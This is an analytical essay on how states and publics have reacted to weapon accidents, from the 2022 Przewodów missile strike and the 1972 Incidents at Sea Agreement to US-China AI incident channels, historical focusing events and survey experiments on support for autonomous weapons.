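On 15 November 2022 Russia fired many missiles at Ukraine. At 3.40 that afternoon, a missile hit a grain-drying facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two workers. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack on it could have brought the whole alliance into the war.

The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, initially reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story. Poland's foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador to demand an explanation, according to Meduza (2022).

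Calling the missile "Russian-made" revealed little about who had fired it. European Security & Defence's *Assessing the Causes of the Przewodow Incident* (2022) discusses a fragment of a 5V55, a missile for the S-300 air defence system, which both Russia and Ukraine used. Soviet engineers designed the 5V55, and a factory near St Petersburg made most of them, but a plant on the outskirts of Kyiv also made some.

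The flight path was better evidence. That night, US President Joe Biden said the trajectory made it unlikely that the missile had come from Russia. Pwn All The Things' *Polish missile strike*, a blog post that followed the early claims, warned that Russian forces could still have fired it from outside Russia, such as from ships or occupied parts of Ukraine. But three American officials told the Associated Press that Ukrainian forces had probably fired the missile at an incoming Russian one.

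On 16 November Polish President Andrzej Duda called this highly probable, and NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said there was no sign of a deliberate attack, according to DW's *Ukraine updates*. The allies thus had a likely answer in about a day, but Poland's justice minister did not announce the prosecutors' firm conclusion that the missile was Ukrainian until September 2023, more than ten months after the strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Says Missile That Killed 2 in 2022 Was Ukrainian*.

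### Whose word counted

Russia's denial turned out to be correct. Its defence ministry said it had struck nothing within 35 kilometres of the Polish border, according to The Insider. Western governments had little reason to trust this, because Russia had denied planning to invade Ukraine before doing so nine months earlier. Russia benefited because the United States and its allies had their own data on the missile's flight.

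Ukraine, which was on good terms with Poland, was wrong about the missile's origin. On 16 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the missile was probably Russian and asked for access to the site and to his partners' data, *Ukraine war latest* (Terajima, 2022) reported. Information from Poland and the United States led Ukraine to begin correcting its position, according to OSW (2022), a Polish research centre. Zelensky may well have believed what he said, since a government under missile attack does not immediately know where each of its interceptors has gone.

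The White House added that Russia bore ultimate responsibility no matter who had fired the missile, because Ukraine was defending itself. This let NATO governments blame Russia for two deaths without treating them as an attack on the alliance.

Przewodów is a weaker test of restraint than Mian Channu, because the allies had nobody to retaliate against once they thought the missile was Ukrainian. Their restraint was tested on the first day, when many people believed Russia had killed two Poles, and Poland and its allies chose to check where the missile came from before responding.

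### What a mass attack would take away

It helped in 2022 that the damage was small, that the victim or other countries had tracked the missile, that none of the governments wanted a war, and that each of them had time. Suppose a software flaw makes A's twelve patrol boats sink five of B's ships within an hour.

The damage would no longer be small. B would still have tracking data, but the data would now suggest a coordinated attack instead of an error.

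B might also have much less time to decide. In 2022, the danger from each missile ended when it landed, and nothing suggested that more were coming. A's boats would still be at sea with missiles on board. If B expected them to fire again, it could lose more ships while waiting a day for analysts, and it might attack the boats just to protect the rest of its fleet.

Both governments may want to avoid a war, as India and Pakistan did, but B cannot observe A's intentions. In 2022 Pakistan could infer that India had not meant to attack partly because the missile did so little damage. Five sunken ships would suggest to B that A did mean to attack.

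These cases are therefore good evidence that governments can absorb a single stray weapon, even between nuclear rivals, but much weaker evidence that they could absorb a mass attack. However, an unintended mass attack should be much rarer than a single stray missile, because the same fault would have to affect many weapons before anyone stopped them.

### Rules for warships that meet

Governments can prepare for such moments with confidence-building measures, agreed practices that make states less likely to misread one another. The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

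In the 1960s, U.S. and Soviet naval ships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this speed to the talks' practical nature and to the navies' success in keeping them away from political attention.

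The agreement regulates behaviour that the other side can see. Ships must keep clear of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Ships watching the other side must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, and must use recognised signals to show what they are about to do. Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger shipping. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés, and their officers meet every year to review them.

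None of this limits how many ships a navy may have or what weapons they carry. It doesn't require inspectors either, because a captain knows when another ship has pointed a gun at his ship.

### Did the 1972 agreement work?

American officials said in the 1980s that dangerous encounters had become much rarer, but improved relations between the two countries in the early 1970s could explain part of the decline. Better evidence for the agreement is that both navies kept using it after relations worsened again.

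Other countries copied the American agreement. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed agreements of this kind with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Their navies probably saw some use in the American agreement, but we can't infer from this how many collisions or battles it prevented.

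The agreement worked less well when one side meant to cause trouble. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Yet a Russian deputy foreign minister said the following year that there was room to update the agreement, so Moscow apparently still saw some use in it. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) saw no prospect, with Russia at war in Ukraine, of the toasts that had marked the fortieth anniversary.

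The agreement therefore works best at preventing accidents between navies that want to avoid them. This limits its usefulness, but the "one event" scenario begins with that sort of accident.

### A version for autonomous weapons

Rules written for captains and pilots are hard to apply to crewless craft. According to CNAS, the 1972 agreement did not protect the Reaper drone that the United States lost in 2023.

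Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on autonomous incidents in a 2021 report for CNAS, taking the 1972 agreement as a model. Applied to the disputed strait between A and B, such an agreement could include five measures:

| Measure | What A would do | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell B when and where its boats may fire without approval | It helps B find the boats |
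| Marking | Show an agreed light or radio signal on any boat in that mode | B cannot check that the signal is honest |
| Shared signals | Program the boats to send a standard warning and recognise a standard reply | An attacker could send the reply as a trick |
| Agreed areas | Keep boats in automatic mode out of shipping lanes and a buffer zone | A and B may both claim the same water |
| Malfunction channel | Report an unintended shot at once, recall the boats and then send evidence | B may not answer, or may not believe it |

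Shared signals might have prevented the deadly attack on the frigate, despite the boat's mistake about the frigate's radar. The boat could have been built to send a warning first, and to hold fire if a ship replied and turned away. This rule would be harder to apply to a missile or a fast drone, which might leave no time for a reply.

Marking would not have stopped the shot, but if B's captain had seen beforehand that the boat could fire by itself, a later claim of software error would have sounded more plausible. But Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that people care less about attacks on machines, so marking might also make B's crews more willing to fire at a boat they knew was empty.

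Agreed areas pose a political problem in a disputed strait, where any line on the map may look like a concession. The Americans and Soviets largely avoided this problem because their agreement covered only waters outside national territory. A and B could perhaps describe the agreed area as a safety measure that leaves both claims unchanged.

### What if a state lies about a malfunction?

A government that has deliberately tested a rival's defences can also blame its software, and an agreement that treats malfunctions leniently might encourage this.

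Suppose B thinks an accident and a deliberate probe are equally likely, and expects A to claim a malfunction in either case. B then learns nothing from A's claim and still puts the chance of an accident at 50%.

It learns more if A does something that a liar would find costly. Imagine that A would recall its other eleven boats within the hour in 80% of genuine accidents, but in only 20% of deliberate probes, because a state that is testing B wants to keep its boats in the strait. If A does recall them, the chance of an accident becomes

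(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80%.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning shows why an agreement should specify actions as well as explanations. The owner of a weapon that fires without orders could be required to withdraw every weapon of that type from the area, pay compensation and keep the type out of use until it provides evidence of a repair. An owner that fired deliberately to test the other side and lied about it could also do all this, but it would lose money and its position, so it would have less reason to try again.

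These duties should apply whatever the cause turns out to be. Russia paid compensation after the Dogger Bank shooting while still defending its admiral, which spared the two governments an argument over guilt that neither could have won. India's first explanation of the BrahMos launch did not match its final one, although nobody has shown that the launch was deliberate. A state may need months to find out what went wrong, but it can know within minutes that it ordered no attack. It would do better to say so immediately and leave the cause to the investigation than to guess at a cause and have to change its explanation.

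### Hotlines that nobody uses

India did not use its hotline in March 2022. China went further and suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen the hotline, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

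A government may refuse to talk to show its anger, or because its officials have not yet agreed what to say. Better telephone links will not solve either problem. But A could prepare a short message in advance, saying that the shot was unintended and the boats are turning back, then send it to B's navy and broadcast it on an open frequency. B would not need to answer, and could check by radar whether the boats were leaving.

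Regular contact between the officers who would handle an incident should also help, and this is one benefit of the yearly meetings under the 1972 agreement. But politics can interrupt this contact, as it did when the 2022 suspension stopped direct military talks between the United States and China when they were most useful. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that American officials used unofficial meetings of experts to float ideas for restarting the talks.

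### Evidence without the code

A will not show B the software that selects its boats' targets, because B could use it to hide from the boats or fool them. An agreement that required each side to inspect the other's code would therefore fail. The 1972 agreement regulated what ships did, and most of the measures in the table could do the same for boats. B can see whether a boat sends a warning, stays out of a buffer zone or goes home when recalled without inspecting its code.

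An investigation needs more, but not the whole program. The most useful records would be the commands the boat received, the mode it was in and the data that led it to fire. The secure recorders that Altmann and Sauer suggest could store these. A could also send B a cryptographic fingerprint of each record as the boat makes it, a short string that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it later. The fingerprint would not reveal the record's contents. B could use it to check that A had not rewritten the log after the attack, but not that the recorder had logged events accurately.

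Even these records might reveal a sensor's range or a weakness that B could exploit. A neutral group could examine them and report only whether anyone had ordered the shot. Rivals should agree on such an arrangement before an incident, since Ukraine and Poland argued over access to the site at Przewodów despite being on friendly terms.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their officers reviewed the rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two governments have published no equivalent for autonomous weapons. They have instead been working on three arrangements, none of which is complete.

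The first is a memorandum on communication between the two armed forces in a crisis. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported in September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, that the two sides had agreed to sign it as soon as possible. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a joint working group met in early November, but that progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting, says the delay arose because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed over how much the document should cover. It also says that experts consider the existing arrangements suitable for a collision at sea but inadequate for a major crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

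The two presidents also agreed in September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* reports that before the summit, American and Chinese security experts had proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, along with limits on AI in nuclear systems and human control over major cyberattacks. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working yet.

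It is also unclear whether the channel would cover an incident involving a patrol boat. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent presented the channel alongside exchanges on testing advanced models before release, which suggests he was thinking more of general AI systems than of weapons. He leads the talks from the Treasury, but a call about a stray missile would have to reach a naval headquarters within minutes.

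The third arrangement is a spoken understanding about human control. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said both had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Nobody has said what counts as a major action. A decision to invade surely would, but the scenario starts with one missile from one boat, which might not.

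Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Without them, officials will find it hard to decide which incidents a channel should cover or who should answer the call. The 1972 negotiators had an easier task because their navies had been colliding for years, so they knew which manoeuvres they wanted to stop.

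## Accidents that changed how governments treated a weapon

Hotlines and notification rules are meant to limit what a rival does after an accident. The "one event" scenario also predicts a reaction from voters and allies, who may turn against the weapon. Governments changed their policies after fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, after one American bomber crashed in 1966 and another in 1968, after nerve agent killed sheep in Utah in 1968, and after a drone strike killed a family in Kabul in 2021. None of these weapons was autonomous, and in every case the accident was one of several causes of the policy change.

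Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden harm that puts an issue on the political agenda. John Kingdon popularized the idea in the 1980s, and Thomas Birkland tested it on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power accidents in his book *After Disaster* (1997). In Birkland's account, such an event is rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. Officials therefore have little chance to manage the news, and groups that had been losing the argument gain attention.

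Kingdon argued that policy change needs a workable proposal and a favourable political climate as well as attention. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil pollution law within 18 months, but it had already been arguing over such a law for more than a decade.

### Fallout on the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5.

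The test became a public scandal when the boat reached port on 14 March with a sick crew. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which helped run the tests, at first called this one "routine", according to the magazine Distillations. The commission's chairman gave a fuller account on 31 March in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954). He said the boat had been "well within the danger area", blamed the crew's skin damage on chemicals in the coral rather than radiation, and denied reports of widespread contamination of fish.

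The boat had in fact been 14 miles outside the danger area, which the navy had drawn to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. In July a cannery on the American west coast found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. Strauss also alarmed people by accident when reporters asked how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be and he answered that it could destroy any city.

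According to *The Power of Protest*, Japanese women started a petition against nuclear weapons that eventually gathered 32 million signatures, equal to about a third of the population. In August 1955 the movement held a world conference in Hiroshima and set up a permanent national organisation, so it could continue without news coverage. By then one of the fishermen had died, and the United States had paid Japan $2 million in compensation.

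American policy changed much more slowly than Japanese opinion. Within weeks of the accident, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed that the nuclear powers stop testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea because the Soviet Union could cheat or use the pause to catch up. President Dwight Eisenhower saw the damage to his country's reputation and complained in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but he was reluctant to overrule Strauss's commission (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

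The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing only in late 1958, more than four years after the accident. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt that March, which put pressure on the United States, and a conference of scientists had then concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect most tests. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended it during the Berlin crisis. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

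By then they had other reasons to sign. President John F. Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections, which they could not agree on, so they left those tests out of the treaty. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground.

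The Lucky Dragon probably had its greatest influence on which tests the treaty banned. The public feared fallout, and the treaty dealt with that. It did much less about the weapons themselves, and Burr and Montford think it even made developing them easier by making underground testing routine.

### Bombers at Palomares and Thule

From 1958 the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. The main programme, Chrome Dome, had up to 12 in the air at once. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers, a B-52, hit its refuelling aircraft over Spain and broke apart. Three of its four hydrogen bombs landed near the village of Palomares, and two of those scattered plutonium. The navy lifted the fourth out of the sea 11 weeks later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011).

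American officials tried to reassure people, and the US ambassador swam off Palomares in front of the press. Spain barred nuclear-armed American aircraft from its airspace within weeks, but the flights continued on other routes.

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 caught fire over Greenland because somebody had put spare seat cushions too close to a heat source. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed onto the sea ice near Thule air base, where its four nuclear bombs broke up and spread plutonium. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory and was due to hold a general election within 48 hours.

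The American embassy in Copenhagen urged Washington to stress that the crashed bomber had been "diverted" to Thule. This was false; the aircraft had been circling the base on a regular mission to watch over its radar. According to *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* (Kristensen, 2004), the story became the official account and fed rumours in Denmark for more than 30 years. The day after the crash, the Air Force ordered nuclear weapons off all its airborne alert aircraft.

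This was the fastest change in the four cases, and a single accident clearly set its date. But the programme was already shrinking. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it was down to four aircraft by the time of the Palomares crash, because the United States had many more long-range missiles and better warning of an attack. Bombers could also wait on the ground, ready to take off, as they did after 1968. The Air Force gave up a dangerous practice it no longer needed much, and kept the bombers and the bombs.

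### Dead sheep in Utah

On 13 March 1968, a US Army jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent that kills in tiny doses, during a test at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert. Some of it drifted out of the test area. Over the next few days, about 6,000 sheep died or fell ill on nearby grazing land, but no people died.

The Army first denied carrying out any test that could explain the deaths. About a week later, a Utah senator released a Pentagon document describing the spraying. The Army then paid the sheep's owner but did not formally accept responsibility.

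This was mainly a local story until almost a year later, when an NBC television programme about chemical and biological weapons prompted Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, to start asking questions, and it became national news. The sheep deaths soon became one of several complaints. In the spring of 1969 Americans learned of an Army plan to carry old chemical weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. That July, nerve agent leaked at an American base on the Japanese island of Okinawa, where the public had not known there was any, and about two dozen people needed treatment.

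On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited research on them to defence. He also said the United States would never use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile for retaliation. Congress separately restricted the transport and open-air testing of chemical agents.

So Nixon gave up biological weapons, which had played no part in the accident, and kept chemical weapons, the kind that had killed the sheep. Military usefulness explains this better than public anger. His advisers thought that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Chemical weapons had stronger defenders in the armed forces, who wanted to deter the Soviet Union from using its own.

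The war in Vietnam also influenced Nixon's decision. Other governments were criticising the United States for using tear gas and herbicides there, and the announcement let him show restraint without giving up either. Dugway helped start the review that led to the decision, but it had little influence on what he decided.

### A drone strike in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, American drones followed such a car for eight hours after it stopped at a suspected Islamic State compound. One drone then fired a missile that killed ten civilians, including seven children. The people watching had mistaken the driver's ordinary stops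 and cargo for preparations to bomb the airport.

The military acknowledged within about six hours that there might be civilian casualties, but commanders kept insisting they had prevented an attack. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". Officials defended it until media reports cast doubt on their account, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon admits Kabul drone strike killed only civilians* (2021). On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie apologised and called it a tragic mistake. In U.S. Central Command's transcript (2021), he denied that anyone had rushed the strike but said there had been no time to study the normal pattern of life around the target.

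An Air Force review found that the drone strike did not violate the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The review blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. The crew of the *Vincennes* had made a similar error in 1988, but under far greater time pressure.

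In January 2022 the defense secretary ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan, released that August, had 11 objectives and 133 actions. It put specialists in the regional commands, provided for a shared database of incidents and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research and training.

The Kabul strike was only one of several causes of the plan. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, traces the plan to nine studies from 2013 to 2022, only one of which was about Kabul. Congress had already required a policy on civilian casualties in 2018. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes the plan as a response to press investigations of strikes in both Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from outside groups. Most of the proposals already existed when the Kabul strike made the subject urgent.

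The reforms did not last. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Two senior officials then proposed major changes to the programme. No decision followed, but the department stopped paying for the database and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer be complying with a policy that federal law requires.

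Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection programme, expecting them to agree. None chose to abolish it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine preferred the mildest cut offered, which would have removed 65% of the staff, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command argued that losing the specialists would make the command more likely to misidentify targets. The staff still fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

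The Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine in 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The center also developed an AI assistant that cut the time to assess civilian surroundings by 97% in one Army exercise. That figure measures only the speed of the assessments, not their accuracy.

In April 2026, after American strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran, a senior Pentagon official proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff. In August, Defense One reported that a partial revival might come soon. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the United States sent no delegation when the international group on civilian harm, which it had founded with the Netherlands, met at NATO headquarters.

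### What moved policy

Most of these cases shared three conditions: people kept up the pressure after the news had faded, officials had an alternative they could adopt, and the change gave up little military advantage.

| Accident | Who kept up the pressure | Alternative | Military cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Dragon | A mass movement in Japan, then protesters in many countries | Testing underground | Low once underground tests could continue |
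| Palomares and Thule | Mainly the Spanish and Danish governments | Missiles, and bombers waiting on the ground | Low |
| Dugway | Scientists, journalists and members of Congress | Nuclear weapons, with chemical ones kept for retaliation | Low for biological weapons, higher for chemical ones |
| Kabul | Journalists and human rights groups | Proposals from earlier studies | About $80 million a year |

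Thule does not fit the first condition well. The Air Force acted within a day, before any movement could form, and it was responding more to an ally's anger than to public opinion at home. The other three cases fit better, and they show why a change can come years after the accident. Campaigners need time to organise, and officials may need time to find an alternative that the armed forces will accept.

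The third condition risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to call a weapon unimportant after a government has given it up. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs did not think testing was a minor thing to give up. But they dropped their opposition to a ban in 1963 once they could go on testing underground, which is evidence that how much they had to give up affected their position.

The conditions also explain the start of a reform better than its survival. The Kabul reforms cost little and were backed by law, and most commanders wanted to keep them, but a new defense secretary could still undo most of the work by cutting staff and funding. The 1963 treaty was harder to abandon because other countries had signed it and would have noticed the first test.

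State A would face a similar choice after its patrol boat killed nine sailors. Campaigners against autonomous weapons are already organised, and A has an obvious alternative in requiring an officer's approval before the boats fire. How much this would disadvantage A depends largely on B. If B's boats could still fire without approval, A's navy would probably argue, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1954, that stopping would only help the rival. A ban on automatic mode in the disputed strait therefore looks more likely than giving up the boats.

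The robotaxi company Cruise is a civilian example of an accident that ruined a firm but not its technology. In October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then failed to detect her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb (Cummings, 2026, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*). Three weeks later, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Its competitor Waymo kept driving in San Francisco. The comparison with weapons is limited because a regulator could suspend Cruise's permits and passengers could use another service, while no outside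 authority can suspend a navy's weapons. Cruise also suffered for what it told regulators, so the case can't show how much damage the accident would have done to an honest company.

### Accidents that changed nothing

All four cases are well known partly because policy changed afterwards. Anyone who studies only such cases will overestimate how likely a single accident is to change policy.

A list of earlier accidents allows a rough correction for the bomber crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 Air Force accidents involving nuclear weapons from February 1950 through the Thule crash. Only Thule ended the airborne alert, a rate of 4%. But many of the 25 happened before Chrome Dome existed, and among the five crashes of Chrome Dome bombers the rate is one in five. The earlier crashes may also have made officials readier to act after Thule.

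The first of the five accidents was probably the most dangerous. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Both were set to "safe", but the break-up still set off some of the steps towards arming them, according to a Sandia laboratory report published by the National Security Archive (2014). The Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure and continued the flights for seven more years. The public knew about the crash, but the government kept secret for decades how close the bombs had come to exploding.

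Secrecy can also delay the reaction. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Iraq set off a much larger explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The strike became a national scandal only in 2019, when the Dutch public learned that its air force was responsible.

A higher death toll does not guarantee a stronger response either. In the spring of 2025, American strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, most of them in two attacks. Each of these attacks probably killed several times as many people as the Kabul strike. The Pentagon was already cutting its civilian protection staff at the time and continued to do so afterward.

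## What survey experiments show about errors and public support

After a real accident, it is hard to separate the public's reaction to the error itself from its reaction to the war, the victims' nationality or the government's explanation. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers control what each group reads. These experiments show that people care a great deal about how often an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target, but they provide much less evidence about how people react after it has done so.

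### Carpenter and Horowitz disagree

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. She reported in Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) that 55% opposed them (nearly 40% strongly), 26% supported them and 18% were unsure. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops. When Carpenter asked people to explain their answers, many of those who were unsure leaned towards caution, and one said there was "too much room for error". Supporters most often mentioned protecting American troops, and few mentioned foreign civilians, according to Good Authority.

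*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 Ipsos poll of 18,795 people, in which 61% opposed these weapons and 22% supported them. India was an exception, with 50% in favour.

Michael Horowitz suspected that these answers depended on the situation people had in mind. In a 2016 experiment, he told some Americans that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose. Among people who were told neither, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

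In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only arguments in the weapons' favour. None of his stories had a weapon killing civilians or going out of control, though her own respondents had feared both. She also thought his results were irrelevant to the legal debate. Campaigners for a ban had cited the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Carpenter takes conscience to mean what people think is right, which may differ from what they will accept after reading that a weapon is useful.

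Horowitz replied that some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had left out a version in which they were worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed and he expected bad news to increase the opposition. He also argued that most people know little about the subject, so politicians and campaigners can sway them fairly easily.

The two findings are compatible, since Carpenter measured baseline opinion and Horowitz measured how far good news can move it. But Horowitz didn't test a version with bad news, which matters most for the "one event" scenario. He was probably right about which way bad news would push opinion, though his experiment didn't measure how far.

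### A drone strike with stated risks

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the effect of accuracy more directly. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. He can use a drone with a human pilot who picks the target, or one with a computer program that does. All the participants read that the strike might hit civilians by mistake, then chose which drone he should use.

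| What participants also read | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing more about the risk | 7% |
| Both drones are equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents | about 13% |
| The same, and officers will answer for any unlawful deaths | about the same |
| The piloted drone is somewhat more likely to make this mistake | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much more likely to make it | about 66% |

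The approximate percentages are calculated from the published odds ratios. If 7% chose the autonomous drone, the odds were 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Reading that the risks were equal doubled the odds to about 0.15, which is 13%. Reading that the piloted drone was somewhat riskier multiplied the odds by a further 10.24, to about 1.55, or 61%. The last increase in the table is small enough to be due to chance.

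So a modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. But about a third of people still chose the human pilot when he was much more likely to hit civilians.

The starting figure was low partly because people expected the autonomous drone to make more errors. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk of hitting the wrong target, the average was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the piloted drone.

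Responsibility mattered less than the public debate suggests. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not make them clearly less likely to choose it. Concern about human dignity had a limited effect. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about dignity. Those more concerned about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many of them seemed willing to set this concern aside if the autonomous drone was more accurate.

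This differs from the reasons people give in polls. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite polling in which 66% of opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line, while only 42% worried about technical failures. Some people who object on moral grounds apparently drop their opposition when they see a better accuracy figure.

The experiment also made people choose between two drones, so the 7% figure does not mean that the other 93% would always reject an autonomous drone. Some may have found both acceptable but preferred the piloted one.

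### Outside the United States

A scenario about terrorists might make Americans unusually tolerant of a new weapon. To check this, Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran a 2026 experiment, *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. People in all four countries responded to the risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* This makes it more reasonable to apply the earlier findings to a clash between states, such as the patrol boat case.

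In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) compared autonomous weapons with other military uses of AI. In January 2026, 9,000 people in nine countries rated how appropriate six uses were on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). People would probably have rated an attacking weapon lower.

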